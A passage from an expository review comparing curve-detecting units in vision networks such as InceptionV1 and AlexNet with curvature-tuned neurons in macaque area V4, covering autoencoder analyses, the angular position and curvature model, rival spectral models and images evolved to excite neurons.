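Gorton presented the results as examples and did not systematically count the curve features. The analysis covered only the five-by-five branch, which turned out to be a larger limitation than it first seemed. When Gorton trained autoencoders on the whole layer, no feature was confined to that branch. The most concentrated features, which included curve detectors, had about 80 percent of their positive weights there. An autoencoder trained on a single branch can therefore miss features spread across several.

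### Does the family have a fixed number of members?

If the number of curve features depends on how researchers look for them, the rotational pattern could also be a product of the method. Gorton (2024) examined this in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* with a variation on the autoencoder. For each photograph, a program collected 3b's activity for 16 rotations of the image and 16 mirrored versions, then learned to predict all 32 from the activity for the original alone. Each feature had a separate set of weights for each version, and comparing the sets shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged. A line feature was the same after half a turn, but the curve features were the same only after a full turn, as they should be if they distinguish an arch from an upside-down arch.

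When Gorton grouped features that were similar after some rotation or reflection, the groups largely agreed with the families that the OpenAI group had sorted by hand. An ordinary autoencoder gave less distinct groups. Gorton's method treats rotated copies as equivalent, so it was bound to group them together, but it did not have to separate curves from lines or fur.

A more radical answer is that there is only one curve feature. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that both the ten units and Gorton's features are slices of a single continuous structure. Suppose that a layer represents orientation as the tip of a clock hand, which takes two numbers:

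(cos θ, sin θ)

An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature one fixed direction and a strength, so one feature can represent only one position of the hand. Covering the whole circle takes many features, each for one slice. The number of slices depends on the autoencoder's settings, and the network itself has no such divisions. Fel and colleagues instead used a program that switches whole groups of directions on and off together. The size of a group's activity measures how strongly a feature is present, and the position within the group shows which version of the feature it is.

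They gave each group 16 directions, far more than a circle needs. One group responded to drawn curves of every orientation. As a curve rotated through a full turn, the group's activity traced a closed loop, but the loop was more complicated than a circle. The researchers broke it down into components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn:

m(θ) = Σₙ [aₙ cos(nθ) + bₙ sin(nθ)]

where *aₙ* and *bₙ* are fixed directions in the layer's activity. The component with *n* = 1 accounted for 59 percent of the variation, *n* = 2 for 18 percent and *n* = 3 for 12 percent. The *n* = 2 component has the same value for a curve and for the same curve upside down, so it records the curve's tilt but not which way it bends.

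A sum of enough waves can reproduce any closed loop, so the extra components might have come from noise or from the program. To rule this out, Fel and colleagues kept the *n* = 1 part of the input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same group. The components with *n* = 2 and *n* = 3 accounted for only 0.04 percent each, so the loop's extra structure must come from InceptionV1.

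The single loop and the separate units both describe the same activity, and the test does not show that only the loop is right. The program could find groups because the researchers designed it to use them. On artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes, a single group recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variation in a shape, compared with 53 percent for an ordinary autoencoder. But those data had exactly the structure that the method assumes. In InceptionV1, the next layer still receives the separate outputs of 3b's units, and the experiment did not test whether that layer uses the loop as a whole.

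Under either description, there is little reason to think it matters that InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which they forced half the units to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very poorly but still learned curve detectors, in 16 orientations because the design required it. The curve features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* divide the circle in yet another way. Across studies, a layer's activity changes in an orderly way as a curve rotates, but the orientations that have their own unit vary. A neuron in the brain tuned to an orientation between those of InceptionV1's ten units would have no counterpart among them, even though the layer as a whole represents that orientation.

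## What do curvature-tuned neurons in area V4 encode?

InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to an arc at a particular angle. Many neurons in area V4 of the macaque brain also respond to arcs, but according to the best-known account, the arc must lie at a particular place on an object's outline. On this account, a single neuron might respond to both triangles and teardrops, as long as they have a sharp point at the lower left. A rival view is that such neurons only combine simpler signals about the orientation of edges.

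### Parts of an outline

Pasupathy and Connor had already found V4 neurons tuned to single curves and angles. In *Shape Representation in Area V4* (2001), they studied how such neurons respond when the curves are parts of complete shapes.

They recorded from one neuron at a time in two rhesus macaques. The monkeys earned juice by keeping their eyes on a small white spot for 3.75 seconds, while five shapes appeared one after another in the neuron's receptive field. The shapes were silhouettes in a single color. Their outlines had four to eight segments, each a sharp point, a medium or broad bump, or a medium or broad dent. Combining the segments gave 51 shapes, and rotating these in steps of 45 degrees gave 366 stimuli.

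Many of the shapes share segments, so the experiment could distinguish a neuron tuned to a whole shape from one tuned to a part. All 109 neurons in the study responded to a wide variety of shapes. One responded strongly to certain crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pointed stars, all of which had a projection near the bottom left. A sharp point there produced the strongest response and a rounded bump a moderate one, while a broad curve or a dent had little effect.

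The shapes were centered in the receptive field, so a point at the lower left of the shape was also at the lower left of the receptive field. To find out whether position within the shape or within the receptive field mattered, Pasupathy and Connor tested 33 of the neurons with an effective and an ineffective shape at several positions. Responses weakened away from the center, but the shape with the preferred segment always produced the stronger response.

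In a second test, the researchers used teardrop shapes to study 29 neurons that preferred sharp points. They pointed the tip in different directions and slid it sideways along the shape. If only the tip's direction mattered, the best sideways position would stay the same as the tip turned. In 23 neurons, the best position shifted opposite to the turn, keeping the tip in roughly the same place relative to the shape's center. This is the most direct evidence that the neurons are tuned to a position on the object.

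### The angular position and curvature model

Pasupathy and Connor described every segment with two numbers. The first is its angular position as seen from the center of the shape, with 0° at the right, 90° at the top and 180° at the left. The second is its curvature, meaning how quickly the outline changes direction along its length. Curvature is infinite at a perfect corner, so they converted the raw value *c* to a limited scale:

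c′ = 2 / (1 + e^(−αc)) − 1

The constant α sets how quickly the scale levels off. On this scale −1 is a sharp dent, 0 is a straight edge and 1 is a sharp point.

The angular position and curvature (APC) model gives a neuron one bell-shaped tuning curve for each number and multiplies the two. The predicted response to a shape is

R = k · maxⱼ [ exp(−(cⱼ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(aⱼ − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

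where *cⱼ* and *aⱼ* are the converted curvature and the angular position of segment *j*. The neuron's preferred values are μ_c and μ_a, the widths of its tuning curves are σ_c and σ_a, and *k* is its maximum response.

Neuron a1301 is a good example because the model fits it best of the 109 neurons. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, refitted the recordings and found that a1301 prefers a curvature of 1.0 (width 0.39) at an angular position of 180° (width 23°), which means a sharp point on the left.

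Suppose a shape has a fairly sharp bump, with a curvature of 0.8, at 170°. The curvature term is exp(−0.2² / (2 × 0.39²)), or about 0.88. The position term is exp(−10² / (2 × 23²)), or about 0.91. Their product is 0.80, so the model predicts 80 percent of the maximum response. If the left side of the shape were straight instead, the position term would be 1 but the curvature term would fall to about 0.04.

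The model scores every segment of the shape and uses only the highest value. A perfectly sharp point at the top of the same shape would score almost zero because it is 90° from the preferred position, so it would not change the response. Pasupathy and Connor also tried adding up the values of all the segments, which gave similar estimates of each neuron's tuning, probably because most shapes have only one segment near a neuron's preferred combination. The recordings therefore do not establish that V4 neurons take a maximum.

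### How much the model explains

Across the 109 neurons, the median correlation between the model's predictions and the recorded responses was 0.46. Adding the curvature of the two neighboring segments to the model improved predictions for 94 neurons and raised the median correlation to 0.57. The neuron that preferred a point at the bottom left, for example, responded much more strongly when there was a dent next to the point on the counterclockwise side. Models based on the orientation of edges, or on the direction in which the whole shape was longest, had median correlations between 0.21 and 0.29.

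A correlation of 0.57 means that the larger model explained only about a third of the variation in a neuron's responses. Much of the rest is noise, because neurons respond differently to the same stimulus each time and each shape appeared only three to five times. Pasupathy and Connor estimated that noise made up about 42 percent of the variation, and that the model explained about 55 percent of what remained. Adding a second preferred segment, which could excite or inhibit the neuron, raised that share to about 70 percent.

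The 109 neurons were not a random sample of V4. The researchers isolated 409 neurons and often passed over those that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. They expected that an unbiased sample would include many such neurons. They also acknowledged that their stimuli, silhouettes with no texture or internal lines, may have been far from what many of the neurons respond to best. Pospisil and colleagues suggested that neurons that seem to encode curvature may also be selective for the texture or color of objects that matter to the monkey.

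### Could orientation and spatial frequency be enough?

V4 neurons might not represent curvature at all, according to David, Hayden and Gallant (2006), in *Spectral receptive field properties explain shape selectivity in area V4*. Any image is the sum of many striped patterns with different orientations and different spatial frequencies, meaning how finely the stripes repeat. The image's power spectrum records how strong each pattern is, but leaves out its phase, which is where the stripes fall. In the spectral receptive field model, a neuron's response is a weighted sum of these strengths:

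R = Σ w(θ, f) · P(θ, f)

where *P* is the power at orientation θ and spatial frequency *f*, and *w* is the neuron's weight for that combination.

David and colleagues estimated the weights from V4 neurons' responses to a large set of natural images. Many of the neurons had two preferred orientations. An arc contains a range of orientations, so such a neuron will respond to some curves even though it has no information about curvature. This model has two advantages over the APC model. It makes a prediction for any image, while the APC model requires someone to divide an outline into segments first, and it needs only the kinds of signal that V1 is known to provide.

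The model makes the unusual prediction that a neuron should respond equally to a teardrop pointing up and the same teardrop pointing down, because turning an image by 180 degrees does not change its power spectrum. Horizontal stripes remain horizontal, and each pattern keeps its strength. InceptionV1's curve detectors would not fit this prediction, since a detector that responds to an arch does not respond to the same arch upside down.

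Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, checked the prediction against the 2001 recordings. For each neuron, they calculated the correlation between its responses to shapes and to the same shapes after a half turn. They compared this with the correlation between other pairs of rotations, because some neurons respond more to certain shapes at any rotation. For 68 of the 109 neurons, the two correlations were about the same. A few neurons responded more similarly after a half turn, but simulated neurons that followed the spectral model had far higher correlations than most of the real ones.

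They also fitted both models to three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. The spectral model has 153 weights, while the larger APC model has nine parameters. The spectral model fitted the first set better but predicted the new data worse, a sign that it had partly fitted noise. The APC model made better predictions for 77 of the 109 neurons, including all 20 of the neurons that it fitted best.

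These results make the spectral model a poor explanation of curvature tuning, but they do not rule it out for V4 as a whole. The neurons it fitted best looked like ordinary orientation-tuned neurons, which Pasupathy and Connor had often left out, so the model probably fits a larger share of neurons in V4 than in this sample.

### Does the preferred curve stay the same across the receptive field?

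A neuron can respond differently to a shape and the same shape rotated 180 degrees without consistently preferring one curve. Nandy, Sharpee and colleagues (2013), in *The Fine Structure of Shape Tuning in Area V4*, tested for consistency by mapping V4 receptive fields much more finely. They showed shapes made of three short bars joined end to end, with five levels of curvature from a straight line to a "C". The shapes appeared for 16 milliseconds at a time at 25 positions in the receptive field, and single bars appeared at 225 positions.

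Of 93 neurons in two macaques, 80 were selective for shape. Neurons that preferred straight or slightly bent lines tended to prefer the same shape at the same orientation throughout the receptive field. Neurons that preferred strongly curved shapes at one position also preferred curves at other positions, but the orientation of the preferred curve changed. For example, a neuron might respond most to a "C" that opens to the left at one position and a "C" that opens upward at another.

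The responses to single bars suggested why. The preferred orientation of a bar was nearly the same across the receptive field in neurons that preferred straight lines, but varied in neurons that preferred curves. Nandy and colleagues proposed that all these neurons pool orientation signals from earlier areas, and that a neuron prefers a straight line if its signals agree and a contour that bends to follow them if they differ from place to place. This resembles part of the wiring of InceptionV1's curve detectors, which combine lines and small curves arranged along a larger arc.

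The 2001 position tests compared only an effective and an ineffective shape, so they would not have revealed this variation. Nandy and colleagues showed this with two example neurons that preferred curves. The most effective stimulus evoked a stronger response than the least effective one at every position where the neuron responded, even though the full pattern of preferences changed across positions.

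The finding weakens the claim that V4 neurons signal a particular curve wherever the object is, but does not refute it. The joined bars are open lines with no inside or outside, so they cannot show whether a neuron distinguishes a bump from a dent or depends on the center of an object. Later recordings with closed shapes also found more consistency across positions in at least some neurons. Pospisil and colleagues describe a neuron tested with 56 shapes at the center of its receptive field and again after a shift of a sixth of the field's diameter. Its responses at the two positions had a correlation of 0.97. This neuron is an illustration, so it is little evidence of how common such consistency is.

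### The preference for sharp curves

The neurons in the 2001 study preferred a wide range of curvatures, but most often sharp points. The stimuli included sharp points but no sharp dents, so the choice of shapes could have influenced this result. In *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues (2011) replaced the fixed set of shapes with a random, adaptive procedure that could explore an unlimited range of contours. The responses of the 165 V4 neurons they tested were strongly weighted toward sharp curvature, whether it pointed outward or inward.

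The researchers propose that V4 neurons favor sharp curves because the area uses a sparse code, in which any one object activates only a few neurons. Most of an object's outline is straight or gently curved, so neurons tuned to gentle curves would respond to nearly every object. Sharp curves are rarer and more informative about which object is present. In simulated populations with no pressure toward sparse activity, most neurons were tuned to gentle curves. As the researchers increased that pressure, the tuning shifted toward sharp curves and came to match the recordings. A sparse code is therefore sufficient to produce the bias in simulation, although some other pressure could have produced it in the animal.

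### Patches of V4 that prefer curves

Recording from chosen neurons cannot show how curvature tuning is distributed over V4. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) examined the whole exposed surface of the area in six anesthetized macaques. Their first method, intrinsic signal imaging, uses a camera to detect small changes in the light reflected by the cortex, which depend on local blood supply. The screen showed drifting rows of circles, triangles, curves, angles or straight lines.

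Some patches of V4 responded more to circles than to triangles or straight lines. They also responded more to half-circles than to straight lines, so roundness seems to matter more than a closed outline. These "curvature domains" were about half a millimeter across, similar in size to the patches that prefer a particular orientation. They covered about 12 percent of the visible V4 surface, while the orientation patches covered about 22 percent, and the two kinds overlapped less than expected by chance.

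To see individual neurons, the researchers gave cells in two of the hemispheres a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. They imaged 1,923 neurons through a two-photon microscope. Neurons inside the domains generally responded more to curved contours, but neighboring neurons differed a great deal. Some responded mainly to circles, others to curves of a particular orientation, and some also responded to several straight-edged shapes.

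The domains are good evidence that V4 is organized partly by whether contours are curved or straight. They also pose a problem for the APC model, which treats a corner as the most extreme case of curvature. If smooth curves and corners were points on one scale, we might not expect circles and triangles to activate different patches. But a triangle also has straight sides, and the patches that preferred triangles tended to overlap with orientation patches. One neuron in such a region responded strongly both to a triangle and to a single line resembling one of its sides, so its response may not have depended much on corners.

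### Does curvature tuning begin before V4?

Tang and colleagues found no patches in V1 or V2 that responded differently to circles and triangles. Individual neurons there may still be tuned to curvature, because imaging at this scale detects a preference only if neighboring neurons share it. The stimuli may also have been poorly suited to V1. The circles were 2.5 degrees across, so a much smaller receptive field would contain only a nearly straight piece of one. In one animal, the imaging did not even show V1's well-known orientation patches, and the researchers thought the striped stimuli for that test might have been too coarse.

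Recordings from single neurons suggest that V2 carries some information about curves. Hegdé and Van Essen (2007), in *A comparative study of shape representation in macaque visual areas V2 and V4*, tested V2 and V4 with the same bars, angles, arcs and gratings. Every shape characteristic they varied substantially affected responses in both areas.

End-stopping may be a source of curvature signals in V1 and V2. An end-stopped cell responds much less to a long line than to a short one, because it has an inhibitory zone at each end of its excitatory region. A long straight line enters both zones, but a curved line can excite the middle and bend away before reaching them. The cell therefore responds to both curves and short bars, and its response alone does not distinguish them.

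Tang and colleagues found a related pattern in V4, where neurons with stronger responses to curves tended to have smaller receptive fields and more inhibition from the surrounding area. We would expect this if end-stopping contributes to curvature tuning, but a correlation cannot show that the inhibition causes the tuning.

*The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* (Rodríguez-Sánchez and Tsotsos, 2012) showed in a computer model that end-stopped cells can produce curvature tuning. Each model end-stopped cell takes the response of a simple cell and subtracts the responses of two complex cells placed toward its ends. Small end-stopped cells respond best to tight curves and large ones to broad curves. Tilting the two complex cells in opposite directions makes the end-stopped cell sensitive to which way a curve bends. A final stage combines these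 signals at different positions around the shape. The model reproduced the responses of V4 neurons with an average accuracy of 83 percent, without training.

However, whether a curve is a bump or a dent depends on which side of it the object is on, as well as on the way it bends. The same arc can be the top of a ball or the upper edge of a hole in a larger shape. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, pointed out that the 2012 model and other models built from oriented edges could not tell bumps from dents, although the APC model requires this distinction. They added model border-ownership cells, whose response to an edge depends on which side of it the object is on. In their model, a segment counts as a bump if the curve bends toward the inside of the shape and as a dent if it bends away.

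They then fitted the last stage of the model to the 2001 recordings without assuming that each neuron has one preferred segment. The fitted neurons combined several parts of a shape from across the receptive field, with about as much inhibition as excitation. If that is right, neuron a1301 responds to more than a point on the left, and the APC model describes only the strongest part of its tuning. But the last stage had more than 14,000 possible weights for each neuron and fewer than 366 responses to fit them to, so the researchers had to favor solutions in which most weights are zero. The combinations they found depend partly on that choice.

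## How closely do network units match V4 curvature tuning?

In 2018, Pospisil and colleagues also fitted the APC model to units in AlexNet, by showing the network the shapes that the monkeys saw. Many units fitted the model about as well as good examples of V4 neurons do. But the photographs that excite the best-fitting units showed that some of these units respond mainly to something other than curvature.

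### Giving AlexNet the monkeys' test

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8. A unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every unit in the layer before it, so it can respond to any part of the image. FC8 has one unit for each of the thousand ImageNet categories.

Most layers have several stages, such as filtering, rectification and pooling, and the researchers tested the output of each stage separately. This gave 22,096 units, although the network has only 10,568 separate sets of learned weights. The stimuli were the silhouettes from 2001, 362 images in all, drawn in white on black. The largest was 32 pixels wide. That is too big for Conv1, whose filters span 11 pixels, but fits inside the receptive fields of all later layers with room to move the shapes around.

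Although AlexNet was trained on photographs, its convolutional layers responded to silhouettes with about as wide a range of responses as to photographs. From FC6 onward, the range for silhouettes was a half to a third as wide. About 13 percent of the units responded to none of the shapes, and 7 percent responded to exactly one. The comparison with V4 excludes units that were much more or much less selective among the shapes than V4 neurons are.

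For each remaining unit, a program searched for the APC model whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. The median correlation in every layer from Conv2 onward was somewhat higher than the V4 median of 0.48. That comparison favors the network, because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies and a unit's doesn't. After the researchers corrected for this noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer. The best-fitting V4 neuron also had a higher correlation than any unit, though the highest correlations in the two groups were close.

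The researchers ran two controls on these fits. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again, the correlation fell below 0.07 for 99 percent of the units, so the model cannot fit just any set of responses. They also tested a copy of AlexNet with random weights. None of its units reached the highest correlations found in the trained network, but 14 percent had correlations above 0.5, which is about what a typical V4 neuron achieves before noise correction. A moderate fit is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned anything about curves.

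### Moving the shapes

A V4-like unit should also prefer the same shapes when they appear elsewhere in its receptive field. Pospisil and colleagues measured this translation invariance with a single number:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ)

*pᵢ* is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position *i*, Cov is the covariance, SD is the standard deviation, and both sums run over every pair of different positions. TI is 1 if moving the shapes weakens all the responses by the same factor, and 0 if the responses at different positions are unrelated.

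The formula gives more weight to positions where the unit responds strongly. Suppose a unit's responses have standard deviations of 4, 4 and 1 at three positions. Responses at the first two positions are perfectly correlated with each other, but neither set is correlated with responses at the third. The average of the three pairwise correlations is 0.33, while TI is 16 / (16 + 4 + 4), or 0.67, because the weak responses at the third position count for less.

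For comparison, the researchers used 39 V4 neurons that El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy had tested with up to 56 shapes at three to five positions. In AlexNet, translation invariance (TI) rose steadily with depth, but only the four deepest layers, Conv5 to FC8, had medians close to or above the V4 median.

Convolution alone does not make a unit tolerant of position. It guarantees only that when a shape moves, the copy of the unit at the new location responds as the first copy did, not that any one copy responds the same way to the shape at both places. Pooling helps, but the random-weight network had the same pooling and much lower translation invariance (TI). Units in its fully connected layers rarely exceeded the trained network's median TI, so most of the tolerance comes from learning.

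Unit 3591 in FC7 had the best combination of the two scores, with a correlation of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91. The best V4 scores were a correlation of 0.80 and a TI of 0.97, but they come from different experiments on different neurons, so no recorded neuron is known to have both. Among 100 randomly chosen FC7 units, only a few came close to this pair of V4 scores, but many scored higher than the average V4 neuron.

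### Units that fit the model for other reasons

Unit 113 in Conv2 resembles a classic V4 neuron when the shapes are centered. Its responses had a correlation of 0.78 with the angular position and curvature (APC) model, and the fit indicates a preference for a sharp point at the upper left. The eight shapes that evoked its strongest responses all have a point there. The V4 neuron a1301 has nearly the same fit, with the point at the left.

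The resemblance disappears when the shapes move. With the stimuli 13 pixels left of center, Conv2-113 still responded at 87 percent of its maximum, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to those at the center. Its responses to photographs explain why. Lines at a particular orientation excite the unit most, and texture running at roughly right angles to them suppresses it most. It responded to the pointed shapes because their long edges have the right tilt. Textures and accidental alignments drive units like this as well as object borders do.

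The same mistake is possible in animal studies. Pasupathy and Connor tested positions away from the center with only two shapes, and only in some of their neurons. A neuron that detects oriented lines could have a good fit and go unnoticed, which gives some support to the suspicion that part of V4's curvature tuning comes from simpler orientation signals.

Deeper units keep their preferences wherever the shapes appear, but they respond much more strongly to some photographs than to any silhouette. For the ten most V4-like units in each layer, Pospisil and colleagues compared the strongest response to any of 50,000 photographs with the strongest response to any shape. The response to the photograph was about twice as large in Conv2 to Conv4, four to five times as large in FC6 and FC7, and more than eight times as large in FC8.

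| Unit | Preference according to the APC model | Photographs that excite it most | Fit | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | Sharp point, upper left | Lines at one orientation | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Conv5-144 | Sharp point, top | Wolf ears, steeples | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Conv5-161 | Gentle bump, toward the top | Rounded heads of white dogs | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| FC7-3591 | Slight dent, toward the top | Starfish, upright ears | 0.77 | 0.91 |
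| FC8-271 | Slight dent, toward the top | Red wolves | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The last row is the clearest case because the unit's function is known. FC8-271 is the network's output for the category "red wolf". A researcher who tested it only with silhouettes would describe it as a neuron tuned to a shallow dent near the top of an object, which is the gap between a wolf's ears, while one who started from photographs would call it a wolf detector. Five of the ten most V4-like units in FC8 represent animals such as foxes, wolves and impalas, and the other five represent rounded things such as golf balls and bathing caps.

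The silhouettes reflect a real property of these units, since ears and rounded tops help identify the objects. Shape is probably one of several cues the units respond to, along with texture, color and background.

The units between these extremes are the better candidates. Some Conv3 to Conv5 units respond to the same kind of border in photographs as in the simple shapes. Conv5-144 prefers shapes with a sharp point at the top, its best photographs show pointed tops, and rounded forms suppress it. Other units in these layers detect whole circles, and the APC model describes them as preferring a certain curvature at any angular position. Pospisil and colleagues recommend units from Conv3 to Conv5 as working models of V4 curvature tuning. But Conv3 and Conv4 units generally had lower TI than V4 neurons, so most of the layers where photographs best support the match do not have the most V4-like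 tolerance of position.

V4 neurons prefer photographs too. In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) recorded from 128 sites in V1/V2, V4 and IT in two macaques, using 754 photographs and artificial images. In all three areas, the best photograph generally drew a stronger response than the best striped patch, curved shape or spiral. In V4, the median difference was 0.93 standard deviations in one monkey and 0.59 in the other. A neuron with an excellent APC fit could therefore prefer photographs, as FC8-271 does, though perhaps not as strongly.

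Lieber (2025) notes in *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images* that convolutional networks identify objects more by texture than by shape, while primates rely mainly on shape. To study how V4 handles the two, Lieber's group made images that change in steps from an object to a texture. If networks already favor texture in their middle layers, a unit and a V4 neuron could respond similarly to silhouettes but differently to these images.

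### Can a unit predict a neuron's responses?

Fitting the APC model to both systems compares them only indirectly, since a unit and a neuron can each resemble the model without closely resembling each other. Pospisil and colleagues also compared units and neurons directly. For each of the 109 V4 neurons, they found the AlexNet unit whose responses to the shapes best matched the neuron's, then compared that match with the fit of the best APC model for the neuron. To keep the choice among 22,096 units from giving the network an unfair advantage, they selected the unit on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this 50 times.

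The APC model and the network units performed about equally well. The APC model predicted 56 neurons better and a network unit predicted 53 better, but the difference was statistically significant for only 21 neurons, split 11 to 10. The two also captured much the same information. When the researchers removed what the APC model explained from each neuron's responses, the best unit's median correlation with the remainder was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the APC model on the original responses.

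A single unit thus describes a V4 neuron's shape preferences about as well as a five-parameter formula does. The unit has the advantage of responding to any image, but the formula is much easier to understand.

The referees of the article by Pospisil and colleagues wrote in the published review that the outcome was almost inevitable, because networks and primates both adapt to natural images, objects have curved borders, and convolutional networks tolerate shifts by design. The researchers answered the last point with the random-weight network. They also argued that the two systems differ more than the objection assumes. The macaques grew up in an animal colony and had probably never seen examples of most ImageNet categories. AlexNet has no feedback from later layers to earlier ones, and it never has to grasp an object.

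The reply is stronger on tolerance of position, which has experimental support, than on curvature. A colony also contains objects with curved borders. The researchers were also looking for a feature that physiologists had already described, so the result is open to the worry that Olah and colleagues raised about the order of discovery. Pospisil and colleagues acknowledged that only a minority of units combine a good fit, tolerance of position and photographs that support the same conclusion.

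### How the InceptionV1 curve units compare

The best-understood curve detectors are the ten units in InceptionV1's layer 3b, which the OpenAI group tested mainly with photographs and drawn arcs. Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet with closed shapes. Comparing the 3b units with V4 neurons therefore combines results from different stimuli, and the units and neurons differ on at least three points.

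The first is position relative to the object. An arc that bulges upward, like an arch, can form the top edge of a disc or the edge of a bite taken out of the disc's bottom. The APC model treats these as very different features, a bump at 90° and a dent at 270°, and a V4 neuron that follows the model should respond to only one. A 3b unit that prefers arches should respond to both, because filling in the drawn shapes or changing their brightness made little difference to these units. Showing the 362 silhouettes to the 3b units would test this prediction.

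AlexNet's units might pass such a test by responding to brightness rather than to position on the object. Every silhouette was white on black, so the inside of the shape was always the bright side. Conv3-020 prefers the upper border of bright forms and is suppressed by the upper border of dark forms. In this set, a unit like that can tell a bump from a dent without any information about where the object is. Repeating the experiment with black shapes on white would separate brightness from position, and Pospisil and colleagues expected that such shapes would reveal units that prefer dark forms. They report that curvature-tuned V4 neurons keep their preferences across a range of colors, but they did not test this in AlexNet.

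The 3b units and V4 neurons also differ in the degree of curvature they prefer. The ten 3b units differ from one another mainly in orientation. They respond best to fairly gentle arcs, and to a corner only to the extent that it resembles one. V4 neurons vary in how sharp a curve they prefer, and many prefer sharp points. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* describes patches 200 to 500 micrometers wide that prefer different degrees of curvature or different orientations of a curve. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports separate patches for curves and for corners.

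This gap would probably narrow if we compared V4 with a whole network instead of one family of units. InceptionV1 has detectors for corners and tiny curves in its third layer, and in AlexNet, unit Conv5-144 responds to points and Conv5-161 to rounded tops. The two fields also measure curvature differently. The OpenAI group varied the radius in pixels, while physiologists scale their shapes to each neuron's receptive field, so a curve that counts as gentle in one kind of study may not in the other.

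The 3b units tolerate changes in color, brightness and size well, but their tolerance of position is harder to judge. AlexNet's middle layers had lower translation invariance than V4, and 3b is only the fifth layer of InceptionV1, so we should not assume that a single copy of a 3b unit keeps its preferences across its receptive field. Its strongest weights lie along an arc, so a short piece of curve should excite it at one orientation near the middle of the arc and at another near the end. Nandy and colleagues found a similar pattern in V4 neurons that prefer strongly curved shapes, so the 3b units may resemble some V4 neurons more closely in this respect than the APC model does.

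### Images made to excite V4 neurons

Researchers can also search for the image that most excites a V4 neuron, rather than choosing shapes in advance. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this at MIT in 2019 with a network trained to recognize objects. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* analyzes V4 recordings of this kind from three macaques and describes the steps. The animals first saw 640 gray images of objects on random backgrounds. For each recording site, the researchers built a digital twin from AlexNet's internal activity, used it to compute images that should excite the site, and showed those images to the animals.

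The neurons responded about 40 percent more to the images than to natural images, on average, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. For most of the neurons tested, the researchers could also raise one neuron's activity with little increase in its neighbors. This is strong evidence that AlexNet's features contain much of what V4 neurons respond to, but weaker evidence that any one unit matches any one neuron, because the prediction came from a model built on the network's activity.

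The predictions were also much less accurate for the generated images (about 54 percent) than for natural images (nearly 90 percent). A model can match a neuron's responses to ordinary pictures but not to unusual ones, and the image it predicts will excite the neuron most is unusual by design.

The image computed for one V4 neuron shows combing, which is a set of lines perpendicular to the curve. The neuron may prefer these lines, or the network used to compute the image may have added them. Showing the neuron the same curve with and without the lines would help distinguish between these explanations.

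Rose and colleagues used a method that does not require a model of the neuron. An image-generating network produced 30 random pictures, the monkey looked at them, and an evolutionary algorithm used the neurons' firing rates to choose the network's inputs for the next batch. The final images drove the neurons significantly more than the first batch in 86 percent of V4 experiments in one monkey and 93 percent in the other. Some V4 images contained gratings or comma-shaped objects.

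To test whether these images were more curved than those from other areas, the researchers fed the evolved images into AlexNet and measured the responses of 249 FC6 units, selected because they prefer curved stripes to straight ones. The images from V4 sites excited these units most, with an average standardized response of 0.10 in one monkey and 0.11 in the other, compared with about −0.12 for V1/V2 images and 0.02 for IT images. The differences are small, around a tenth to a quarter of a standard deviation, but the order was the same in both animals and agrees with decades of recordings.

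The test may be circular, because the image generator had learned to reconstruct pictures from the FC6 activity of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. But the same generator made the images for all three areas, so its training cannot easily explain why the V4 images ranked highest.

The evolved images also show that silhouettes are much simpler than the images V4 neurons prefer. Rose and colleagues measured an image's complexity by the share of its component wave patterns needed to reconstruct it. The median was 0.033 for the curved shapes used in earlier V4 studies, about 0.16 for images evolved for neurons across the three areas, and 0.49 for photographs. Images evolved in the same way for AlexNet units scored 0.21. Rose and colleagues concluded that AlexNet is probably sensitive to features that neurons in the ventral stream only partly prefer.

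The result of such a search depends on the image generator as well as the neuron. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, each neuron guided two searches at once, one using a generator of realistic objects and one using a generator of looser, texture-like patterns. The two searches often reached images that looked different overall but shared important local details. V4 neurons aligned better with the texture-like generator. A curve in one of these images may therefore be only part of what the neuron prefers, and details that recur in both searches are a safer guide to its preference.

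Low activity in a V4 neuron, like high activity, seems to correspond to particular visual features. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used models of V4 neurons to screen 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses each formed visually coherent groups.

AlexNet's V4-like units also respond to some shapes and are suppressed by others. Conv5-144 responds to pointed tops and is suppressed by rounded forms, and Conv5-161 responds to the rounded tops of white dogs' heads and is suppressed by human faces below the eyebrows. The APC model has no term for suppression, so a good fit doesn't show whether the same shapes suppress a unit and a neuron. In the model that Mehrani and Tsotsos fitted to the 2001 recordings, inhibition was about as strong as excitation, which suggests that the APC model misses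 a large part of V4 tuning.

### Smaller models of single neurons

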